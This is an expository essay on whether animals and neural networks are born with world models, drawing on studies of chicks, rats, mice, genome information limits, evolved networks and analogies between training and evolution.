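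Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara (1995) ran a version of the rod experiment with chicks. They imprinted the chicks on a triangle partly covered by a bar. The chicks later approached a complete triangle in preference to one with a piece missing where the bar had been.

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive Physical Reasoning About Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks*, tested whether chicks take the size of a hidden object into account. Each chick lived alone with one object and got used to rejoining it after it went behind either of two identical screens. In the test, after the object had disappeared, the chick faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have been hiding the object. Chicks consistently went to that screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object and so had not learned by touch that it takes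 up space. Practice at finding the object behind screens may have taught them that hidden objects persist. But both practice screens were big enough to hide the object, so the practice can't have taught them that a small screen won't hide a large object.

In the preprint *Object Permanence in Newborn Chicks Is Robust Against Opposing Evidence*, Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues (2024) removed the practice too. They raised chicks in chambers with display screens for walls, so the chicks saw only what the screens showed. In the first experiment, no object ever passed behind another, and the chicks still passed tests on hidden objects. In the second, the chicks' experience contradicted object permanence, because every object that went out of sight reappeared somewhere else. The chicks saw thousands of these events and not one normal disappearance, yet in the tests they behaved just like chicks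 raised with objects that stayed where they were hidden.

A learner that relied on its data would have come to expect teleporting. The experiment is therefore better evidence for innate content than any study of infants, since the chicks kept a prediction about the world when all their evidence was against it. Some doubt remains about what the chicks predict, because the rule "go to where the object was last visible" would produce much of the same behaviour without representing a hidden object. That rule fits the 2011 results less well, because those chicks had to choose between screens by the object's size. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to people, whose infants are far less developed at birth than chicks. Researchers can also train a neural network on the same views that a chick had in such a chamber.

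Controlled-rearing experiments don't always support the view that knowledge is innate. Zador mentions Yoichi Sugita's 2008 finding that monkeys raised without seeing any faces preferred faces when they first saw them. But when Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys this way, in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (2017), the monkeys looked more at hands than at faces, and their brains lacked the patches specialised for faces that other monkeys have. Any innate preference for faces seems too weak to survive every kind of upbringing.

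### The rat's sense of place

Researchers can study spatial knowledge directly in the brain. A rat's hippocampus and the regions next to it contain several kinds of cell that together form a map. A *head-direction cell* fires when the rat faces a certain way, such as towards the door. A *place cell* fires when the rat is in a certain spot. A *grid cell* fires in many spots, which form a pattern of triangles across the floor, and it may keep track of distance travelled. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that this system doesn't need experience of space to develop, because it organises that experience.

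In 2010, two groups tested the idea by recording from rat pups as they first left the nest, at about 16 days old. The studies were *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*, by Wills, Cacucci and colleagues, and *Development of the Spatial Representation System in the Rat*, by Rosamund Langston and colleagues. Both found head-direction cells that already worked like an adult's, and place cells that were mostly less stable. Grid cells appeared last. Scientific American's *Lost?* reported that the groups disagreed about when, with Langston's group finding early grid cells at day 16 and Wills's group finding mature ones at day 20. The groups probably used different standards, since a 2014 review by Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, puts the first stable, adult-like grid cells in both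 studies at day 20 or later.

Pups can use part of the system almost at once. The same review describes an experiment in which pups aged 16 days and older wandered away from their littermates on a platform 1.5 metres wide and came back by a shorter route, even when it was dark and they couldn't smell or hear the other pups. To do this, a pup has to update its estimate of where it is from its own movements, which is a simple use of a transition function.

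Rat pups could still learn something in sixteen days. Bjerknes, Langston and colleagues (2014), in *Coherence among Head Direction Cells before Eye Opening in Rat Pups*, showed that head-direction cells already fire in a coordinated way before the eyes open. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, a preprint, looked at an even earlier stage. Their method treats the activity of a whole group of cells at each moment as a single point, with one coordinate per cell, and looks for the shape the points make over time. If the two ends of the robot's corridor were joined, so that going right from cell 5 led to cell 1, its states would form a ring. Headings also form a ring, because a rat that keeps turning ends up facing the way it started. The grid pattern repeats in two directions instead of one,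 so its states form the surface of a doughnut, or *torus*.

The ring was present by day 9 and the torus by day 10, when pups cannot yet see, walk or hear properly. The activity gradually lined up with landmarks only after pups began to explore, at around day 15, and it settled into stable grid patterns by three weeks. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as largely preconfigured and then aligned with the world through action.

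This early timing counts against theories that need vision. In 2014, the only network model of how the head-direction system develops relied on learning from a visual landmark, according to a review by Wills and colleagues, but rats don't open their eyes until about day 14. The timing doesn't rule out learning from movement. The review also reports that pups start turning on the spot at day 3 and do it most at day 7, and that by day 8 their sense of balance responds to rotation almost as it does in adults. A ring that appears by day 9 could therefore result partly from the turning pups have already done. The torus is harder to explain this way, because pups at day 10 have barely begun to move from place to place.

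Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, tried removing the shape of the surroundings. Some rats spent their first two to three months in an opaque sphere, which has no corners or upright walls. Others lived in an opaque cube or in a large cage full of objects. The researchers then put them in a square box and counted the cells with a clear grid pattern:

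| Upbringing | Day 1 in the box | Day 3 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 of 31 | 1 of 32 | 6 of 28 |
| Cube | 4 of 27 | 4 of 32 | not tested |
| Cage with objects | 8 of 53 | 9 of 33 | not tested |

Growing up in the sphere delayed the grid pattern by about a week but didn't prevent it, and had no clear effect on head-direction cells. Adult rats that moved into a sphere for ten weeks after a normal upbringing showed no delay. Ulsaker-Janke and colleagues suggest that the grid may have been intact all along, and that the young rats needed a few days to learn to anchor it to a room with walls. The samples are small, but this explanation fits the later finding of a torus at day 10.

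Place cells have a similar division, which Zador summarizes by saying that the scaffolding for the map is innate while the specific maps are learned. *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties* reports that rat pups form a new place-cell map when they enter a new environment, just as adults do, even before they have stable grid cells.

### Sequences for places not yet visited

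Some findings suggest that more than this is present before experience. When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in sequence. During later rest, the same cells often fire in the same order within a fraction of a second, which researchers call *replay* and usually interpret as the rat consolidating a memory. In *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011) reported that some of these sequences also occur before the first run. They proposed that the resting brain organises cells into sequences that later help it encode a new route.

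The dispute is largely about statistics. Suppose five place cells fire in the order A, B, C, D, E on a new track. Five cells can fire in 120 different orders, so a random burst would match the track order, forwards or backwards, one time in 60. If the rest period beforehand contained 600 bursts in which all five cells fired, about ten would match by chance. Defenders of preplay claim that there are more matches than that. But some cells tend to fire early whatever the rat is doing, so the orders aren't equally likely, and researchers disagree about how to allow for this. Silva, Feng and Foster (2015), in *Trajectory events across hippocampal place-cells require previous experience*, concluded that such sequences appear only after the experience. Defenders of preplay have since reported it in two further datasets and argued that statistical mistakes can hide it.

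The track may not be entirely new to the animal, either. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats could see an arm of a maze but not enter it, and the preplay appeared after the experimenters had put food there. The rats may have been planning a route through a place they had already seen. However, *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* describes preplay in 24-day-old rats that had grown up in spheres and had never run along a long straight track.

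Preplay, if it is real, could occur even if rats have no innate map of places they haven't visited. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* simulates a network whose cells form random, overlapping clusters, and the network produces preplay without any stored map. The cells fire in certain orders because of how they are connected, and on this account they come to represent locations along the animal's path only when it enters a new place.

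### A map that is plainly learned

An older experiment shows rats learning a map from experience. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made fewer errors each day. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth day made about as few errors as the group that had always found it.

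A learner that changes its choices only through reward would need far more than one reward to learn 14 correct turns. The rats must have learned the layout during the ten days without food, then used it once they had a reason to. Tolman called this *latent learning* and argued in 1948 that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. Pezzulo and colleagues treat such a map as roughly a world model of space, as opposed to a set of rewarded responses.

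Rats may inherit a tendency to explore and to record what they find even without a reward, though not the layout of a laboratory maze. The 2014 review by Wills and colleagues describes a study in which rat pups began exploring an arena between 17 and 25 days of age, each making the change almost overnight. Because an animal that stays in its nest has nothing to map, such a tendency would affect the map by determining what data the animal gathers.

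### Activity before the senses work

The brain can also supply its own data. Before a mouse opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. Xinxin Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Waves Prime Visual Motion Detection by Simulating Future Optic Flow*, found that for a short period these waves tend to travel in the same direction that the scene will later move across the retina when the mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves over a longer period, cells in the superior colliculus, a part of the brain that processes vision, developed abnormal responses to the direction of motion.

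This result makes it harder to separate learning from innateness. The brain adjusts its connections in response to patterned activity, much as it does once the eyes are open, but the activity comes from the retina's own wiring. What the mouse gains still counts as innate, because it has never seen anything move. The process resembles training an AI system on synthetic data. The result also suggests one way a chick could hatch with expectations about moving objects, although nobody has shown that retinal waves produce such expectations.

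Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues (2025), in *Preconfigured Neuronal Firing Sequences in Human Brain Organoids*, studied small clumps of brain tissue that were grown from stem cells and never had any senses. They found that some neurons in these organoids fire in a consistent order during bursts of activity, while others vary. Slices of newborn mouse cortex had a similar mixture. When the researchers separated cortical cells and grew them in a dish, the mixture was absent, so the order seems to depend on how tissue assembles itself during development.

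The organoid sequences resemble those in the preplay debate and make it more plausible that a brain has ordered activity before it has any experience to record. But an organoid has no body or surroundings, so its sequences can't be predictions about anything.

### Scaffold and content

A scaffold is the structure and learning rules that shape what an animal learns, and content is what the animal represents about the world itself. The findings divide roughly like this:

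| Case | Scaffold | Content present without the experience | Content learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrowing mice | Movements for digging | The shape of the burrow, perhaps only as a rule for action | None found |
| Looming shapes | Wiring from the eye to flight or freezing | That a growing dark shape is dangerous, perhaps only as a response | Where the shelter is |
| Chicks | Imprinting | Hidden objects persist and take up space | Which object to follow |
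| Infants | Attention to movement and novelty | Disputed: continuity and solidity of objects | Disputed: the same principles |
| Rat's sense of place | Ring and torus | That space continues in the same way in every direction, if this counts as content | The map of each place |
| Preplay | A stock of firing orders, if the effect is real | None | Which places the cells stand for |
| Latent learning | Exploring and recording without reward | None | The layout of the maze |
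| Retinal waves | The circuit that makes the waves | How a scene flows during forward motion | What actual scenes contain |
| Organoids | Ordered firing | None | None |

The rat's torus is the hardest to classify. It contains no facts about any particular room, so it counts as scaffold. But it represents every part of the floor in the same way, which is the same kind of built-in assumption as the corridor robot's shared weights. The expectation that hidden objects persist is more clearly content, but it is almost as general, since it applies to a hen, a red ball or anything else a chick might imprint on. None of the experiments discussed here found an animal that knew the layout of a place it had never been in.

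## How can a genome carry a model of the world?

If a newly hatched chick expects a hidden object to stay where it disappeared, something in the egg must have produced that expectation. DNA carries most of the information a parent passes on, but its capacity is limited. Comparing that capacity with the size of a brain narrows down what an animal could inherit.

### Why a wiring list won't fit

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador estimates that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) connections. A list of them would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each connection, which takes about 37 bits, because 37 bits can distinguish 2³⁷, or 137 billion, neurons. The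 whole list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The comparison understates how far the genome falls short, because it assumes that every base pair describes the brain and leaves out the strength of each connection. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small to hold the list.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Naming one neuron among 302 takes 9 bits, so a list of the neurons each one connects to would need about 63,000 bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, enough for more than 3,000 copies of that list. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, so their genome could specify every connection, although this doesn't prove that it stores them as a list.

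A large brain has to grow from rules. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size. Other rules depend on cell-surface molecules that help a growing nerve fibre find the right partner. Rules can also repeat a pattern. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, consists of many copies of one small circuit.

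A world model can also be a list or a rule. In a slippery corridor with 1,000 cells, the transition tables for "left" and "right" have a million entries each, but all of them follow from the rule that a move succeeds with probability 0.8 unless a wall blocks it. An animal could inherit such a rule if it held in its ancestors' environment, but not the position of a carpet that somebody put down last week.

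### Ready at birth or better later

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. As an example, he describes an AI system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year. Some AI researchers have concluded that children must have a powerful way of learning without labels. Zador replies that even this wouldn't explain how a colt can walk within hours of birth or how a spider is born able to hunt, because they have had hardly any data to learn from. He thinks much of an animal's ability comes from evolution, and that its innate wiring lets it learn the rest quickly.

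However, innate behaviour can't keep up with surroundings that change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Competence at birth therefore trades off against greater skill later.

Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a simple survival formula. An animal's chance of dying in each period is a fixed risk multiplied by the share of things it gets wrong. Suppose the risk is 2% a day. An animal that gets 98% of things right from birth has a 99% chance of surviving its first month. An animal that starts at 50% and improves steadily to 100% over the month has an 86% chance. The second animal makes no mistakes after that, but its overall chance of still being alive takes about another year to match the first animal's. So a species that lives for a few months should be born ready, while one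 that lives for decades has time to learn. The formula leaves out parental care, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues also built an algorithm based on the bottleneck. A large network performs a task, and a much smaller "genomic network" generates the large network's weights. Only the small network has to pass from one generation to the next.

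In their first test, the large network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers. Each of its units had a label of ten binary digits, which stood for molecular tags that a neuron either has or lacks. The genomic network took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used one genomic network for each of the two layers of connections and a third for the middle units' thresholds. Together these had 1,973 adjustable numbers, 322 times fewer than the large network. Each generation had three steps:

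1. The large network trained on the task for a short time, using 10,000 images.
2. The genomic network trained to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it could.
3. The genomic network generated a full set of weights, and the next large network started from these.

The researchers repeated the steps 500 times. The genomic network was too small to memorise every weight, so it had to find regularities in them. They then measured how well the large network performed before any further training:

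| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights is about 10% accurate on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on the digits fell to that level, so the genomic network had encoded which connections should be strong as well as the overall mix of strengths. In the video game BeamRider, networks scored almost as well as a fully trained network from the start, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

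This head start didn't make the networks learn faster. From 76%, the compressed photograph network improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76% through training.

The inherited weights helped with one new task but not another. Starting weights designed for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. Starting weights designed for photographs helped a great deal with house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights from a trained photograph network worked equally well, but required 92 times as many numbers. When only the earliest layers were passed on, the compressed version did better than the direct copy. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the photographs.

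Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah ran. With ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back, but with the compressed networks it ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both the compressed networks and direct copies of trained networks did badly at first. The compressed networks recovered within several hundred attempts, while the copies took much longer.

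These experiments are good evidence that a small set of rules can carry a skill, but they don't show that it can carry a world model. The networks all labelled images or chose actions, and none predicted a next state. The photograph network also shared weights across positions, a design that the researchers supplied and didn't count as part of its genome. The compression is far below the factor of 600,000 for a human brain, although the method could compress larger networks more. Doubling the number of units quadruples the number of possible connections but adds only one digit to each unit's label.

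The method also departs from biology, because step 2 copies what one generation learned into the genome of the next. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and animals don't normally evolve this way. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that this step is unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect resembles that of natural selection.

### Wiring that works with almost any weight

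Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, tested how well networks can perform tasks through their wiring alone, without trained weights. They looked for networks that perform a task when every connection has the same weight, whatever that weight is. Their search starts with networks with very few connections. They test each network on the task several times, using a different shared weight between −2 and 2 each time. The search favours networks with high average scores and few connections, then makes altered copies of them by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing how a unit responds to its input.

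In one task, a network moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. When all connections shared the same random weight, the best evolved network scored 515 on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary network. Training each weight separately raised the scores to 932 and 918. Another evolved network recognised 92% of handwritten digits when all its connections shared the best single weight, about the same as a simple classifier with thousands of trained weights.

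The pole-swinging network is small enough that we can see how it works. Some connections push the cart back towards the centre of the track, while others push it when the pole is still. Together, they swing the pole up. The network follows a rule for action, as the oldfield mouse may when it digs its escape tunnel, and does not predict where the pole will go.

Gaier and Ha also returned to the racing-car task, in which Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had scored 906 using M, the network that predicts the next frame. The evolved network received only the compressed video frames. It scored 375 with a random shared weight and 893 with individually trained weights, so better wiring could replace most of what M contributed in this task. But the evolved network also depended on learning, because the network that compressed the frames was already trained.

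The evolved networks fail if each connection gets its own random weight, mainly because the weights' signs no longer match. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gets around this by searching a standard network with random weights for a subset of connections that already performs well. However, that subset works only with those particular weights, so a genome would have to specify them too, which would take something like the list that doesn't fit in the genome.

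Finding evolved wiring also takes a great deal of experience. The search for the pole-swinging network tested nearly 200,000 networks, in 1,024 generations of 192. None of them learned during its own lifetime, but the search used the results of all their attempts.

### How learning can steer evolution

Natural selection can't copy learned weights into a genome, but learning can still influence what evolves. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) by simulating an extreme case.

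Their imaginary organism has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ arrangements helps it reproduce, and arrangements close to that one give no benefit. One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 makes the connection present, allele 0 makes it absent, and allele ? leaves a switch for the organism to set. The organism "learns" by trying random switch settings, and stops if it finds the good arrangement.

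Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, restates the other settings. Each generation has 1,000 organisms, and each organism gets 1,000 learning trials. Each gene starts as ? with probability 0.5, and as 1 or 0 with probability 0.25 each. The good arrangement has all 20 connections present, so 0 is always the wrong allele.

Without learning, and with only the alleles 1 and 0, a random organism has about a one-in-a-million chance of having the right arrangement. A population of 1,000 would take about 1,000 generations to produce one by luck, and mating would probably break up its set of genes straight away. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem without learning.

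With learning, an organism can succeed if none of its genes is 0. This has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, so there are about three such organisms in the first generation. A typical one has 13 switches with 8,192 possible settings, so 1,000 random trials find the right setting about 11% of the time. An organism with only 10 switches succeeds 62% of the time. Averaged over all the possibilities, the chance that at least one organism succeeds in the first generation is about 40%.

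Organisms with more correct genes tend to succeed earlier, and those that succeed earlier have more offspring. Selection can therefore favour a partly correct genome, which would be worthless without learning, even though no organism passes on its switch settings. According to Houghton, allele 0 disappears within about 20 generations, leaving about 55% of the genes as 1 and 45% as ?.

Learning doesn't reduce the total amount of trial and error. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms, with up to 1,000 trials per organism, could involve 20 million trials, far more than the number of possible arrangements. But this requires only 20,000 organisms, and a learning trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism.

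The selection pressure to make a connection innate weakens as learning gets easier. Once only a few switches are left to learn, most organisms set them correctly within a few trials, so those born with the right settings gain little. The same might apply to a world model. Natural selection could favour animals that are born closer to knowing, for example, that hidden objects still exist, but if the young can learn the rest in minutes, making that knowledge fully innate brings little advantage.

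Hinton and Nowlan point out that the organism must recognise the good arrangement when it finds it, so some sense of success has to evolve first. They also note that the effect matters little if evolution could reach the solution through a series of small improvements. Their organisms only guess, but Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, used networks that learn, and found that evolution was fastest with a moderate amount of learning. With too much, good and bad genomes end up performing equally well, so selection can't favour the good ones.

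### Evolving a better learner

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026), a preprint first posted in 2025, combines evolution with gradient descent. Each network inherits starting weights and trains briefly on a task. The algorithm scores the networks after this training, but passes on the winners' starting weights, with small random changes, rather than their trained weights. It therefore selects for weights that are easy to train, whether or not they work well before training.

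After 2,000 generations of learning to balance a pole, evolved networks that had not yet been trained did no better than ordinary untrained networks. They kept the pole up for about 5 time steps, compared with 7 for ordinary untrained networks and 1,000 for networks trained in the usual way. But they chose the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance.

In a second task, the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations, their error before full training didn't fall, but the training they needed to master the task dropped from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. Shuvaev and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, a better start but no faster learning. So performance at birth and speed of learning can evolve separately, and an animal that seems to know nothing at birth may still have inherited a strong learning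 bias.

The evolved networks also learned to separate all the categories at about the same time, whereas ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before they separated birds from fish. A reviewer of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias*, whose comments eLife published with the paper, suggested that evolution may simply have pushed the network's representations of all the items apart. This would make the facts easier to learn without building in anything about plants or animals.

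The journal's editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. The other reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that went through the same cycles of brief training and random changes without selection, to show how much selection contributed. That reviewer also objected that each network inherits all its weights, as a pretrained network does, so the inherited information passes through no bottleneck. The reviewer who had commented on the representations pointed out that the method is very similar to earlier work on *meta-learning*, in which an outer search looks for starting weights that produce a good network after a little training.

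### The case for learning from scratch

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that most of the brain starts with much less knowledge than Zador suggests. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch within a lifetime. This means that its output is useless to the animal at first, like that of a network with random starting weights, and becomes useful only through learning. The remaining 10% or less doesn't learn in this way. According to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, it contains specific evolved reflexes, for example in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hunger and body temperature.

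On this view, the genome mainly supplies learning rules and a small set of drives that steer learning. An infant might inherit curiosity, hunger and a tendency to look at people, and its cortex would build a world model from experience. The learning rules and the layout of the cortex can both be elaborate, so the infant isn't a blank slate. The view fits well with Hinton and Nowlan's point that an organism must be able to recognise success before it can learn.

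The genome arithmetic is compatible with Byrnes's view but doesn't favour it over Zador's. If each of the 1,973 numbers in the digit network's genome takes 32 bits, the set takes about 63,000 bits, and the human genome has room for nearly 100,000 such sets. So a genome far too small to list the brain's wiring could still hold many specific expectations about objects and animals.

Zador himself notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, which fits Byrnes's view. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that ferrets could respond to visual signals after surgeons redirected connections from the eye to the hearing pathway. This suggests that the cortex can learn from whatever input it gets. But in other studies of such ferrets, the rewired cortex formed less orderly visual maps than normal visual cortex does, so auditory and visual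 cortex may not be interchangeable.

Many innate behaviours don't count against Byrnes either. The superior colliculus, which helps trigger a mouse's flight from a looming shape, is in the brainstem rather than the cortex. The torus in the rat's grid cells is harder for him to explain, because those cells are in the cortex and the pattern appears before pups can walk. He could answer that the torus is part of the layout, or that the cortex learned it from the brain's own spontaneous activity. Supporters of the two views can test them against each other only if they agree beforehand whether such cases count as learning from scratch.

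To find out where a chick's expectations about hidden objects are located in its brain, researchers could temporarily switch off the part of the forebrain that functions like the mammalian cortex, then give the chick the test with two screens. If it still went to the screen large enough to hide the object, the expectation would probably be in an older part of the brain, as Byrnes's view would allow. If it failed, the result would be inconclusive, because the forebrain might be needed only for choosing where to walk. Researchers would also have to record from the forebrain of a chick that had never seen one object pass behind another, and check whether the activity there predicts where a hidden object will reappear. If it does, that would be strong evidence for innate content in a part of the brain that Byrnes expects to learn from scratch.

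Another test is whether animals learn unnatural regularities as easily as natural ones. The chicks raised among teleporting objects didn't seem to, but that experiment doesn't show whether they resisted because the rules of their learning system favour continuity or because of a separate reflex.

Simulations could also help if researchers don't build the answer into them. Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, argues that the usual way of training neural networks, from random weights on large amounts of data, imposes empiricism instead of testing it. He proposes simulating evolution and learning together, so that innate knowledge can appear if selection favours it. It would support Byrnes's view if such networks evolved general learning rules and drives but few specific expectations, even with enough room in their genomes for both, and Zador's if they regularly started life with predictions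 about solid objects. The result would probably depend on how long the simulated animals live and how quickly their world changes, so researchers would have to match both to a real species.

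## Is training a network more like evolution or like a lifetime of learning?

According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026), a child is fluent after tens of millions of words, while developers train a modern language model on tens of trillions. If training corresponds to childhood, the model is a very poor learner. But these counts leave out whatever evolution supplied to the child. A network that starts from random weights may need part of its data to acquire what the child inherited. How unfair the comparison is depends on which stage of a network's history corresponds to which stage of an animal's.

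### Training as a lifetime

People usually compare training to an animal's lifetime of learning. On this view, a new network has a structure but no knowledge, and training changes the strengths of its connections much as experience changes an animal's synapses.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* lists several ways in which training a network is unlike a person's learning. A network, unlike a person, has separate phases for training and use. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but teaching a network a new skill through further training takes a large dataset. That training can also ruin an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, whereas a person's skills fade slowly.

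These differences don't refute the usual reading. Gradient descent might be doing the same job as a child's brain and doing it badly.

### Training as evolution

Buckman proposes that gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to a lifetime of learning. A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. If a user defines three invented words in that window, the model can use them correctly in its next sentence without any change to its weights. On this mapping, evolution and pretraining are both slow processes that compress a huge history into a starting point for fast learning.

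Buckman adds that, under certain assumptions, natural selection pushes a trait in the direction that increases fitness fastest, which would make it a kind of gradient descent. In the slippery corridor, gradient descent raised q, the model's estimate of the chance that a move succeeds, from 0.5 towards the true value of 0.8. Suppose instead that robots inherit q and never learn. Half have q = 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25, and half have q = 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.20. If a robot's number of offspring is proportional to one minus its error, the two groups reproduce in the ratio 0.75 to 0.80. In the next generation, 51.6% of the robots have q = 0.6, and the average q has risen from 0.55 to 0.5516.

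One step of gradient descent from 0.55, with the same step size as before, reaches 0.60. This moves in the same direction as selection but about 30 times as far, though the exact ratio means little because an engineer picks the step size. The difference in feedback matters more, because gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of a network's billions of weights, while selection acts on a single result for the whole animal.

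Buckman admits that the mapping has weak points. A language model has more weights than human DNA has letters, and it is far more capable at the start of a conversation than a newborn baby. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, nearly 190 times what the human genome can hold. So pretraining has no genomic bottleneck, and a pretrained model can store facts about particular cities and novels that no genome could carry. Pretraining data also consist largely of text by people who had already spent years learning, whereas evolution had nothing like that for most of its history.

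### Research as evolution

Another analogy compares training to a lifetime of learning, and evolution to the work of researchers, who choose architectures and learning rules, test them and keep what works. Steven Byrnes, who thinks that most of the human brain learns from scratch, compares the genome to the code that programmers write. He points out that people invented the familiar learning algorithms themselves, and he doubts that an automated search could design much of a better one.

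Comparing researchers' designs to a genome works well in terms of size. The code that defines a network and its training is far smaller than the trained weights, and would easily fit in a genome. But a newly built network can't do anything useful, while a newly hatched chick can already find a hidden object. If the designs correspond to a genome, it is one that specifies almost no content.

In-context learning doesn't fit this mapping neatly, because nobody programmed it and it developed during training. Training can therefore produce a way of learning as well as knowledge. Byrnes doubts that in-context learning is enough by itself, since it doesn't change the weights.

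Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, treats training in a similar way. The essay is about whether AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. Without culture, when an animal dies, everything it learned is lost except for a slight change in which genes are common. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning is passed on, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The calculation relies on a guess that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection.

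Pope argues that AI development differs from evolution because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of networks and deleting each one to make a small change to the design. Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, which is the main way a series of models resembles a series of generations. But the next model's training data can include what people have written since the last one, so pretraining can also pass on some new knowledge, as culture does.

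### Sutton and Karpathy

In autumn 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, who disagree about how far AI should imitate animals. In the interview with Karpathy, *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel summarised Sutton's argument that animals have to make sense of the world without labels, and most do so without language, so an AI system should learn from its own stream of experience rather than from a vast record of what people have written.

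Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, and he doesn't think reinforcement learning could have taught it that. Evolution built the ability in, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network to imitate documents from the internet, which gives it a lot of knowledge to start from. Karpathy calls pretraining "this crappy evolution", meaning the version that is practical with today's technology. He thinks the resulting networks are more like ghosts than animals, because they begin as imitations of people.

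Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because the genome has no room for a list of synapses. Karpathy largely agreed. He said pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds circuits for general skills such as in-context learning. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core, because he suspects models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge.

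Patel's objection is too strong for some animals. The chicks still expected hidden objects to stay put after seeing thousands of them teleport, so they seem to have inherited an expectation about the world as well as a way of learning. The objection may be closer to the truth for people, but that depends on whether Byrnes is right about the cortex. Karpathy's zebra example is inconclusive because the foal might follow its mother by reflex, without predicting where she will go.

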